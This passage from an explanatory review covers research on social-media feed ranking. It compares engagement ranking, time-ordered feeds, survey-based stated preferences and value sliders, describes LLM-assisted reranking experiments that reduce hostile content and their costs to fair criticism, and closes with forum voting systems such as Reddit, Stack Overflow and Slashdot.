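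But the simulation shows only that division could arise this way. Language models asked to play a Republican or a Democrat may act out a stereotype, reposting whatever suits their party more reliably than a person who is tired, busy or more interested in other things. That would produce one-sided networks almost automatically. The simulated users also have no friends, jobs or neighbors outside the network to moderate what they do. And reposts still carried posts to new readers, so the network rewarded authors for getting reactions even though no platform was predicting them.

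The real experiments also suggest that ranking has an effect of its own. On Bluesky, people could repost posts and follow accounts whichever feed they had, yet the engagement feed still showed them more outrage than the time-ordered one. Ranking may therefore speed up a loop that already works without it.

### Time-ordered feeds as a remedy

A time-ordered feed is easy to understand, and its order is hard to dispute. A quarrel in the replies doesn't move a post higher, so an author gains less by starting one. Time-ordered feeds reduced uncivil posts on Facebook, and on Bluesky they kept the amount of outrage in the feed close to the amount in what people wrote.

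Switching to a time-ordered feed also removes any benefits of ranking. Facebook users saw more content from untrustworthy sources when their feeds were time-ordered, although Facebook's emergency changes to its ranking may have exaggerated the difference. People use time-ordered feeds less, which gives platforms a reason to resist them.

Newest-first ordering creates its own incentive to post often. An author who splits one argument into ten posts gets ten places in the feed. It also doesn't help careful critics. Suppose someone posts a false figure at nine in the morning, and a reader spends the day checking it and publishes the right one at six. The correction reaches people who follow the critic and happen to look that evening, but it may never reach those who saw the false figure that morning. The ordering doesn't take into account that one post is worth more than the other.

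The timing of the switch probably matters too. If ranking's influence persists through the accounts people follow, a time-ordered feed should help new users most, because they haven't yet built up a list under that influence. People who have used a ranked feed for years would probably also have to unfollow some accounts. No experiment has tested a time-ordered feed on new users or combined the switch with unfollowing.

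Even a carefully pruned list of accounts doesn't separate the posts a person would choose to read from an author's other posts, so Milli and colleagues asked users about individual tweets.

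## Ranking by what users say they want

Asking people which posts they want is useful only if their answers differ from what their clicks suggest, and sometimes they do. Meta gives Facebook users "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons, and reports that people sometimes like a post and then choose "Show Less."

### Why people stay longer than they want to

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare social media to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl, and the host refills it, assuming the guest loves chips, but the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

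In their mathematical model, a user views posts one at a time and has two decision processes, one impulsive and one reflective. The impulsive process reacts first. With probability $p$ the post appeals to it, and the user moves on to the next post without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective process decides. While its interest lasts, it gains an average value of $v$ from each post, and after each post its interest continues with probability $q$. Every post also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. If the user visits at all, the expected number of posts seen, $T$, and the expected benefit, $S$, are

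$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the posts that the user is glad to see. The second covers the posts that the user goes on viewing after having had enough. Here are some invented cases with $v = 2$ and $W = 1$:

| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Posts seen | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
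| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish the feed worth 9 from the feed worth 1. If it makes the last feed any more tempting, the user expects to be worse off for visiting and stops coming. Usage therefore climbs steadily and then drops to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues liken to quitting "cold turkey". This can happen even if the platform only wants to please its users, because it assumes that longer visits benefit them more.

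A somewhat more tempting feed can leave people better off if the posts that tempt them also tend to be more valuable.

The model assumes that users really want only what their reflective process endorses, which is open to dispute. Someone who asks for documentaries and then watches football may be weak-willed, or may have said documentaries because it sounded more respectable. The case for ranking by stated preference depends on the first explanation being common.

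### What Twitter users said about their tweets

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online work platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed while covering the page so they couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then viewed all of these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions the author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether it was hostile to a political side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

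The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the time-ordered one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets rated | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | 0.12 | |
| Partisanship | | 0.24 |
| Hostility to a political side | | 0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | | -0.17 |
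| Reader's feelings about their own side | | 0.08 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | 0.06 | -0.18 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, and Milli and colleagues had registered their analysis in advance. The pattern was similar when GPT-4 judged the tweets in place of the readers. One of their predictions failed. They had expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms choose rankings that bring users back, but readers felt more of every emotion.

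Participants slightly preferred the tweets in Twitter's ranked feed overall, but they preferred the political tweets in the time-ordered feed. This suggests that the ranking was not simply finding the angry political tweets people would have picked for themselves.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and -1 if they didn't. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed, with ties broken at random. This stated-preference feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranked feed. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Partisanship fell mainly because the feed contained fewer tweets from the other side. The study detected no difference between the stated-preference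 and ranked feeds in how people felt about the two sides after reading them.

Milli and colleagues discuss a Facebook study in which ranking by stated preference reduced how much people saw of their own racial or religious group. They suggest that people may favor their own political side partly by deliberate choice. If so, ranking by what users say they want won't remove that bias.

The small pool of tweets may have exaggerated the tilt toward the reader's own side. Twitter had chosen about half of them for predicted engagement, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Ties are also common because readers can give only three answers. If a reader says yes to 14 tweets, four of them are left out at random. In another version, Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of tweets that were less hostile to a political side. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing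 the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

The reranking was exploratory, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues published the final version in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, but it describes Twitter's ranking in early 2023.

### From a survey answer to a score

Cunningham and colleagues explain that because platforms can't ask every user about every post, they survey a random sample and train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Five of the seven platforms at their workshop already did this. A commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the use of surveys in recommendations "far from pervasive", so the workshop may have attracted the companies most interested in surveys.

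*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) describes how Meta researchers turned survey answers into scores for a video feed. Immediately after recommending a video, the platform asked some users how likely they were to return to view more posts like it. The researchers collected 63,708 answers from 18 countries. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as a yes and the two "unlikely" answers as a no, and dropped the neutral ones. They then trained a model to predict a yes from the platform's existing engagement predictions, details of the video and the user's past behavior.

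If the predicted chance of a yes on the survey is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed bonus on top of its usual engagement-based ranking score. If it is below 0.38, the video loses points in proportion to the shortfall. Between these values, where the model is least certain, the score stays the same.

In a 14-day test, this raised sessions per user by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large, and reduced "not interested" clicks by 2.6%. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports larger gains from asking how well a video matched the user's interests. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

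The predictions are still crude. On Reels, 63.2% of the videos that the new model identified as good matches really were, up from 48.3% under the old rules. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Several platforms found that the same model's accuracy differed between subjects such as cats and politics.

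### What the surveys leave out

People who answer surveys differ from those who skip them. Bakhshi and colleagues corrected for this by estimating each user's chance of responding from their age, region and use of the platform. If light users answer half as often as heavy users, for example, each light user's answer counts double. The correction can't account for differences the platform doesn't record, such as patience.

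Random surveys have an advantage over buttons like "Show Less". On most platforms, only a few percent of users ever use these buttons, and organized groups can abuse them. Surveys are much harder for such groups to abuse because nobody can choose to receive one.

Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Workshop participants said that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get quite different answers. People also tend to choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, partly because "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube has tried to spread the answers out with options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

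Bakhshi and colleagues asked people to predict their own behavior, so someone who expected to give in to a habit they regret could truthfully answer "very likely". These answers improved predictions of who would return the next day, whereas answers to "Was this video worth your time?" made no detectable difference. Yet the second question is closer to what people would judge on reflection. A company that picks survey questions by how well they predict return visits may therefore pick the ones that reveal least about what people regret.

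Short tests add to this risk. Facebook once removed some quality checks, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. Several platforms at the workshop said at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

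### Sliders for values

A yes to one post doesn't show what the person liked about it. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let X users say how much they wanted to see general values instead. They used Schwartz's 19 basic values, the list Epstein and colleagues used to compare X's feed with what users said they valued. GPT-4o rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6, and users set a slider for each value from -1 to 1. A post's score is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the user's slider setting for that value.

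If someone sets "Caring" to 1 and "Wealth" to -0.5, a post about neighbors cooking for a sick man might score 6. A post about a charity auction, rated 4 for caring and 2 for wealth, would score 3.

In the first experiment, 141 people compared their normal feed with one reordered by a value they held strongly. They correctly identified the reordered feed in 76% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves. They recognized the result 73% of the time if they had moved one slider and about 62% of the time if they had moved more than one.

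Some participants could adjust all 19 sliders, and the resulting order of posts was almost unrelated to X's (an average rank correlation of 0.06). Their feeds gave more room to posts about other people's welfare, whereas X's order most favored pleasure and novelty. Both experiments lasted a single session and tested whether people could recognize their feeds, so they don't show whether people would keep using them. Someone might turn up "Tolerance" with good intentions and then lose interest in the feed it produces.

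The system also gives users no direct way to ask for criticism. Accuracy isn't one of the 19 values, so users have no slider for seeing more corrections. A post that contradicts a value gets a 0 for it, the same as a post unrelated to that value. An argument against an old custom would therefore rank higher only if it also expressed another value the user had turned up, such as independent thought.

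Jahanbakhsh and colleagues worry that people might shut out values that compete with their own. One remedy they suggest is to limit how far any user can move a value's prevalence from what is typical for others.

### Designing a feed for someone else

People often mentioned accuracy when they could name the values themselves. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), young American adults first spent one minute scrolling through eight posts and reacting as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from high-quality sources but didn't react to such posts more often.

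Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 people aged 19 to 24 who had reacted to low-quality news while scrolling but then gave that kind of post one coin or none. They left out people without this gap between reactions and coins, so the study can't show how common the gap is. Each participant chose one of three fictional users: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They then built a feed for that person from 15 posts. Eleven of the 20 mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy as a guiding value.

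Near the top, the participants' feeds had more trustworthy sources than a list ordered by total engagement. They mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources about as much as that list did. But the feeds leaned left overall, as did the participants, so they still had some of the tilt towards one's own side that Milli and colleagues had found. One participant disliked posts "trying to say you're wrong" but included them for a user who wanted to see both sides. Another hesitated over a post that was accurate but likely to set the parties against each other.

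The participants may have been more open to opposing views because they were choosing for someone else. But the researchers had also supplied a politically balanced set of posts, and people may make more high-minded choices in a video interview than when they're alone. Two participants wanted to build a trustworthy feed but couldn't tell which sources were reliable, and ended up with something close to the engagement list.

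### Would useful criticism rise or sink?

None of these studies measured useful criticism separately, so the evidence is indirect.

Ranking by what users say they want could reward useful criticism by counting the views of people who read a correction but don't reply. In the thread about Mara's tap water, the reader who points out the misplaced decimal point adds one reply to the count for Mara's mistaken post. If the platform ranked by stated preference, that reply wouldn't raise the post's ranking, and a silent reader who found the correction useful could say so in a survey.

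Facebook has some evidence that users' judgments of quality are informative. In 2019 it asked users in 20 countries whether comments were high or low quality, and the comments they rated highly tended to be less uncivil. Those comments also drew more "love" reactions, though, so users may have rated comments highly for being pleasant as well as for being useful.

A Facebook analysis from 2022 reported more encouraging results after the company added a prediction of dislike to its ranking, based on small signals such as clicking the X in the corner of a post. Survey ratings for "leads to useful political discussions" rose by 4.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. Ranking can evidently demote what people dislike without removing worthwhile argument.

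The people who most need a correction may be the least likely to want it. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study kept attacks on the other side but screened out attacks on their own, along with many of the other side's tweets. Corrections often come from the other side, so they could be screened out too.

Suppose Mara's town divides evenly between people who trust the council and people who don't. Of those who trust it, 80% want more posts like the decimal-point correction, compared with 20% of those who don't. A personalized feed will show the correction mainly to people who trust the council, few of whom believed the lead figure in the first place. If the platform instead gives everyone the same ranking, the correction averages 50%, and a nice photograph of the river will easily outrank it.

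Inaccurate predictions could make this worse. A model that can't measure the quality of an objection may rely on which side its author usually takes, and so score a careful critic like a rude one.

A stated-preference feed would therefore probably be good at removing insults, but much worse at getting criticism to the people whose claims it challenges. Asking users whether a post helped them judge a claim might work better. Mara's supporters may not want more posts like the correction, but some might still agree that it helped. Facebook's question about comment quality was closer to this one, although a partisan can call an unwelcome correction low quality as easily as they can ask not to see it.

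## Reordering feeds to reduce hostility

Software can also judge a post by its text, before anyone has reacted to it or answered a survey about it. Several research teams have used language models to find hostile posts in people's real feeds and move or hide them, without help from the platforms. Their experiments test whether a less hostile feed makes people dislike the other party less, and what drawbacks it has.

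### How outsiders rerank a live feed

The researchers use a browser extension, a small program that participants install, which can change a web page before it appears. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide by Piccardi and colleagues, divides the work into three steps: capturing the feed, rearranging it, and adding anything else the researchers want to show, such as a survey question.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. This is the experiment that Beckwith summarized, and *Science* published the final version of the paper in 2025. When a participant opened the For You feed, X sent the browser about 35 posts, five of them advertisements. The extension intercepted these posts and sent them to the researchers' server, which returned them in a new order about three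 seconds later. People in the control groups waited just as long for an unchanged feed, so the delay can't explain differences between the groups.

A small, fast language model picked out the posts about politics, and GPT-3.5 then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each one. Four asked whether the post expressed dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, or distrust of people in general. The others asked about support for undemocratic practices, support for undemocratic candidates, reluctance to mix with the other side, and a biased reading of political facts. Piccardi and colleagues treated a post as hostile if at least four of the answers were yes. About a third of the political posts in participants' normal feeds met that threshold, or roughly a tenth of everything they saw.

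A browser extension can reorder only the posts the platform has already chosen, although researchers can add posts they have collected elsewhere. It works only in a desktop browser, so it doesn't change the feeds in participants' phone apps.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

The X experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with no changes to anyone's feed for the first three days. All 1,256 people who finished it were Democrats or Republicans. It consisted of two experiments, each with its own control group. One moved hostile posts down the feed, and the other added more of them near the top.

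The server moved a post down by its position times its number of yeses times ten. A post in third place with four yeses therefore fell 120 places, more than the 94 posts the median participant viewed in a day. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91%. In the other experiment, which used posts that X had recommended to other participants of the same political leaning, exposure rose by 23%.

| Result, compared with the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
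|---|---|---|
| Posts moved or added per person per day | 85.4 | 10.9 |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | -2.48 |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 | -2.56 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | -5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | -3.68 | +4.38 |

All the changes in feelings are measured on scales from 0 to 100 and are statistically significant. By the final survey, the effects on anger and sadness had disappeared. The effects on warmth remained, but they are imprecise. For the group with fewer hostile posts, the confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

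The two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, which is reassuring. About three-quarters of participants also said the extension hadn't affected their experience of X, so they are unlikely to have guessed the purpose and answered accordingly. The experiment found no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

Piccardi and colleagues think the Meta experiments found no such effect because the changes they tested weren't targeted enough. A time-ordered feed changes the whole mix of posts, hostile or not, while the method Piccardi and colleagues used singled out the posts most likely to increase dislike.

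The researchers found no significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked and reposted. They expect any real effect to be small. But people whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower spent 42.2 minutes a day on X, compared with 46.8 in the control group. The experiment was too small to rule out a loss of that size, which would matter to a company that sells advertising. Time on X was also slightly lower among people shown extra hostile posts, so both differences may be noise.

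### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used the same technique for much longer and on more platforms. Its organizers invited researchers to propose ranking algorithms, or "rankers", and judges chose eight finalists from 21 entries. Three of the finalists ran in the experiment, along with two rankers the organizers picked themselves. Stray and colleagues tested all five on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025.

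| Ranker | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity, reasoning and similar qualities |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, often with ones that defied party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative backing a Democrat |
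| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected average Republicans and Democrats both to value |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied political leanings, up to 15% of the feed |

Each of the five rankers ordered the feeds of about 1,400 people, and about 2,700 others kept the platforms' own order. The main analysis combined the results for all five rankers, as the researchers had planned in advance.

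Affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations on an index that combined feeling thermometers with questions about having friends in each party. On the thermometers alone, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, as they felt warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own.

Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by about 19 seconds on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it doesn't know why the platforms differed. Diverse Approval was an exception, since it reduced time on X and had no clear effect on Facebook or Reddit.

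People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. They answered questions about whether they had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world.

Only two of the five rankers, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", significantly reduced polarization on their own, by 0.044 and 0.042 standard deviations respectively. The estimates for the other three were also reductions, and the experiment was too small to show whether the rankers' effects differed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that promoting constructive posts only works if a feed also demotes hostile ones, even though the effect was significant for the ranker that did both and not for the one that only promoted constructive posts.

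The rankers differed more in how people experienced them. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes lowered the experience score by 0.068 and 0.064, while Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had no significant effect on it. News is often unpleasant, and both of the rankers that lowered the score added posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow.

Several outcomes did not change detectably:

- well-being
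- support for partisan violence
- beliefs about how much the other side supports violence
- empathy for the other party
- knowledge of recent news

Even Add News, which was designed to teach people about current affairs, had no effect on news knowledge. Short surveys within the feeds found no effects either, perhaps because few people answered them. General trust in other people did rise by 1.7 points out of 100.

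### How much weight a 1.5-degree change can bear

The effect is small and closes roughly 3% of the 51-degree gap recorded in 2020. Stray and colleagues compare it with the historical trend and calculate that it reverses about two and a half years of rising polarization. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds more impressive because polarization has risen slowly.

The researchers also tested ten main outcomes. If the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one result passing the usual 5% test. The fall in polarization passed that test, but the strictest correction for ten outcomes would require it to pass at 0.5%. But the team had registered this outcome in advance, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a change of similar size with a different sample. The agreement among the five rankers is weaker support than it seems,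 because they were all compared with the same control group. If polarization rose in that group by chance, all five would look effective.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for a week and entered the analysis. The dropouts probably didn't bias the comparison, because everyone saw posts in the platforms' normal order for at least the first 14 days, so people who left in the first week can't have been reacting to a ranker. But those who stayed may be unusually patient or interested in the small payments.

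Later losses are more worrying, because only 3,739 people answered the final survey in January. But Stray and colleagues found that people with the new rankers were as likely to respond as the control group, and saw no sign that different kinds of people had dropped out of each group.

The participants were also more educated and more Democratic than the country as a whole (62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic). They qualified if they did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer, so some could have seen their usual feed most of the time.

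The researchers use this last point to argue that a platform could achieve more than they did, since it could also change people's phone feeds. People who become less polarized might share fewer polarizing posts, which would make other people's feeds calmer. And if every feed rewarded constructive posts, journalists and politicians would have a reason to write more of them. These effects could not appear when only a few thousand scattered volunteers had altered feeds.

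The argument about authors fits the evidence that ranking changes what people write, but once authors knew what the software rewarded, some would imitate it while staying hostile. A politician could open an attack with a sentence of compassion, or phrase an insult as a curious question.

A better argument for changing the ranking is that the effect could last, because a platform can keep a ranking running indefinitely. Single sessions meant to reduce polarization, such as conversations and quizzes, shift the thermometer gap by 5.4 degrees on average, but the change tends to fade. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, members of the team are now building similar feeds for Bluesky, which may eventually show whether the benefit persists.

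### Hiding toxic posts altogether

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, found a larger drop in engagement when they hid toxic text instead of moving it. Their extension ran for 742 heavy desktop users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, about half of whom kept their usual content as a control. For the rest, it hid any post or comment that a classifier predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic. This removed 7% of what they would have seen over six weeks.

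Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%. Participants also saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. They spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other sites, mostly social media such as Reddit. If only one platform reorders its feed to reduce hostility, it may therefore lose some of its users' time to competitors.

The toxicity of participants' own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. This gives some support to the argument that calmer feeds would spread, because people who saw less abuse also wrote less of it.

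People may engage less with a less toxic feed without missing the toxic posts. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, though they earned nothing extra for doing so. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think toxic posts make people curious. They found tentative signs that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again, but not profane ones. Participants found a profane post more entertaining than a similar clean one, so a filter that treats swearing and hatred alike will remove some posts that readers enjoy.

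A follow-up suggests that hiding toxic content can also worsen mental health. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and analyzed 664 users. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same amount of content at random had no such effect, so the worsening didn't come simply from having less to read.

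Loneliness rose too, and the effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from friends and acquaintances. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear affiliation came from the user's own side, so people may have lost touch with what their friends and allies were angry about. This fits Milli and colleagues' finding that users want to keep attacks on the other party in their feeds.

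These results are surprising and come from fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no change in well-being, but it used a different questionnaire, and none of its rankers simply hid toxic posts. The 2026 study suggests labeling toxic posts and letting readers decide whether to open them. That would also give harsh but accurate critics some chance of being read.

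### Calmer feeds and accurate beliefs

A feed can reduce dislike without helping anyone learn what is true. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) measured both agreement and accuracy. It used people's votes to choose posts, rather than software that reads them. First, 497 Americans voted on 72 short arguments about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were predictions, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

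Another 995 people then stated their beliefs, read three posts on each topic, and stated their beliefs again. Five rules for choosing the posts competed:

- random choice
- the most votes in total, whether up or down
- the most up-votes from the reader's own political side
- the most even split of up-votes between liberals and conservatives
- the most up-votes from the other side and "pass" votes from the reader's own

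The third rule was meant to imitate personalized engagement ranking. Readers found its posts the most insightful, but it also left them more divided and less accurate than any other rule did. The result is the same in a 2026 version of the paper.

The fourth rule is a simple form of bridging. It produced more agreement than the personalized rule in 65% of comparisons between simulated groups, but less agreement than random choice in 65%. The last rule, which the researchers call intelligence-based ranking, was designed to improve accuracy. Groups using it were more accurate than groups using random choice in 67% of comparisons, but less accurate than groups using the plain count of votes in 83%.

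The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* (2026) reports that the accuracy rule beat engagement-based ranking. In the 2024 figures, it beat only the personalized version of that ranking. The plain engagement count did better than the accuracy rule, although readers rated its posts the least civil and most emotional. Unlike the personalized version, the plain count treated down-votes the same as up-votes. In this experiment, at least, counting disapproval as well as approval led people to uncivil but informative posts.

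That result needs a larger test, because it rests on three predictions, with twelve arguments for each. A persuasive post made people more accurate only if its side turned out to be right. The researchers also set a low bar for success, counting a hypothesis as partly supported if a rule beat any one of its four rivals in more than 51% of comparisons. Even if the rules were equally good, each would meet that bar about four times in five, since it would fail only by finishing at or near the bottom. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) notes that the effects varied greatly by topic and that neither alternative always won.

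### Can a classifier spare fair criticism?

None of these experiments measured how many fair objections their software moved down or hid. The instructions and cutoffs suggest it could have been quite a few.

In the X experiment, Piccardi and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to count posts that discuss a controversial issue from a particular political stance as biased readings of facts. Most political arguments do that, including honest ones. They also found that this trait tended to appear together with dislike of the other party, reluctance to mix with its supporters, and general distrust. Those four traits are enough to demote a post, even if it says nothing in favor of violence or undemocratic conduct, so an accurate but bitter account of a party's broken promises might well be demoted. Human raters largely agreed with the model about which traits posts expressed, but that doesn't show whether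 the criticism in them was fair.

The extension also had a low cutoff for hiding toxic text, so a comment could disappear even if seven in ten people saw nothing wrong with it. Suppose someone tells Mara, "You misread the report and scared half the parents in town. Take this down." If a third of readers would call that toxic, the extension hides it and leaves Mara's polite, mistaken post in place. The Reddit version used in the mental-health study also hid every reply beneath a toxic comment, so it could hide a patient explanation along with the rude remark it answered.

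The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team looked for mistakes of this kind and found some. Stray and colleagues removed classifiers for profanity, sexual language and flirtation because they flagged too many constructive posts. They also removed one for nuance, which had mostly learned to recognize long comments. The ranker that demoted toxicity then used this formula:

$$\text{score} = \text{bridging} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{persuasion} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{toxicity}$$

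Each term averages several classifiers, and "persuasion" presumably covers traits such as moral outrage and scapegoating. To use invented numbers, a well-reasoned but angry objection that scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for persuasion and 0.3 for toxicity would total 0.2. A pleasant thank-you that scores 0.3 for bridging and zero for the other two would total 0.3 and rank above it. The formula lowers a critical comment's score for anger even if the reasoning is excellent.

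The Bluesky experiment comes closest to measuring how much useful criticism is lost when a feed demotes hostile posts. Its redesigned feed showed fewer toxic posts but also slightly fewer constructive ones. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge could provide a better measurement. Its team recorded 196 million posts and comments from participants' feeds but had not analyzed their text when it announced the results. People from both political parties could read a sample of the demoted posts and judge how many made a fair point.

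Diverse Approval was meant to avoid penalizing tone. It used GPT-4o-mini to predict whether average Republicans and Democrats would each find a post valuable, so a blunt criticism could pass if it seemed useful to both. But the researchers never systematically checked these predictions against real Republicans' and Democrats' opinions, whereas X's Community Notes collects ratings from users who tend to disagree.

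Add News largely avoided the problem because it didn't evaluate anyone's criticism, change comment threads or remove anything. Its estimated effect on polarization was still the largest of the five, but people liked their feeds less.

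## How forum votes treat approval and criticism

Forums that let readers vote comments down have recorded disapproval for decades without software to read the text. But a down-vote doesn't record the reader's reason, which may be that the comment is false, rude or off topic, or just that the reader dislikes its conclusion.

### From votes to rank and reputation

Reddit, a message board divided into thousands of communities, gives each comment a score equal to its up-votes minus its down-votes. Up-votes also raise the author's karma, a public reputation total, and down-votes lower it, according to *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* (Dolan, 2026). The score affects who sees the comment. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes how this worked in 2013 and 2014, when Reddit ranked a reply only against other replies to the same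 comment. Reddit showed the top 200 comments by default, so much of a busy thread went unseen.

Subtracting down-votes from up-votes loses information. A comment with 50 up-votes and 45 down-votes gets a score of 5, the same as one with 5 up-votes and no down-votes. Harms (2021) makes this complaint in *Improving on the Karma System* about LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, where a single score made controversial comments look like ones readers were indifferent to.

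People who post notice the mix of up-votes and down-votes they receive, even if it doesn't affect the ranking. In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014), 66 online workers rated how they would feel about receiving various combinations of votes. The share of votes that were up-votes explained 92% of the variation in the average ratings, compared with 88% for the difference between up-votes and down-votes and 41% for the number of up-votes alone.

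Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has long counted votes differently for an answer's rank and its author's reputation. An up-vote and a down-vote cancel out in the answer's score, but the author gains 10 reputation points for the up-vote and loses only 2 for the down-vote. An answer with ten of each has a score of zero and still earns its author 80 points. An author therefore loses little by giving an answer that divides readers.

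The site also takes one point from anyone who down-votes an answer. This discourages careless or spiteful voting, but it also penalizes an expert who marks down a dangerous mistake. The expert can explain the mistake in a comment without losing a point, and a comment is more informative than a down-vote, but it doesn't lower the answer's score.

A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good, once proposed similarly deducting points from users who cast votes that count extra. In the discussion under *Overall karma vs agreement karma*, another user objected that a fixed deduction would not matter to someone with thousands of points but might matter to a newcomer. The same objection applies to Stack Overflow, where losing one point is least likely to deter users with thousands.

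Slashdot, a technology news site, lets a changing group of users moderate comments and gives each of them a few votes. To vote, a moderator chooses a label such as "Insightful", "Informative", "Flamebait" or "Troll", which raises or lowers the comment's score by one on a scale from -1 to 5. Readers set the minimum score for the comments they see. Moderators have to give a reason for each vote by choosing a label, and none of the labels means "I disagree". A moderator can still label an argument they dislike "Flamebait", but only by misdescribing it.

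### What one early vote can do

Readers usually see a comment's score before they vote on it. To find out whether seeing the score affects their votes, researchers have to change scores at random, because a comment with a high score may attract more upvotes because it is good.

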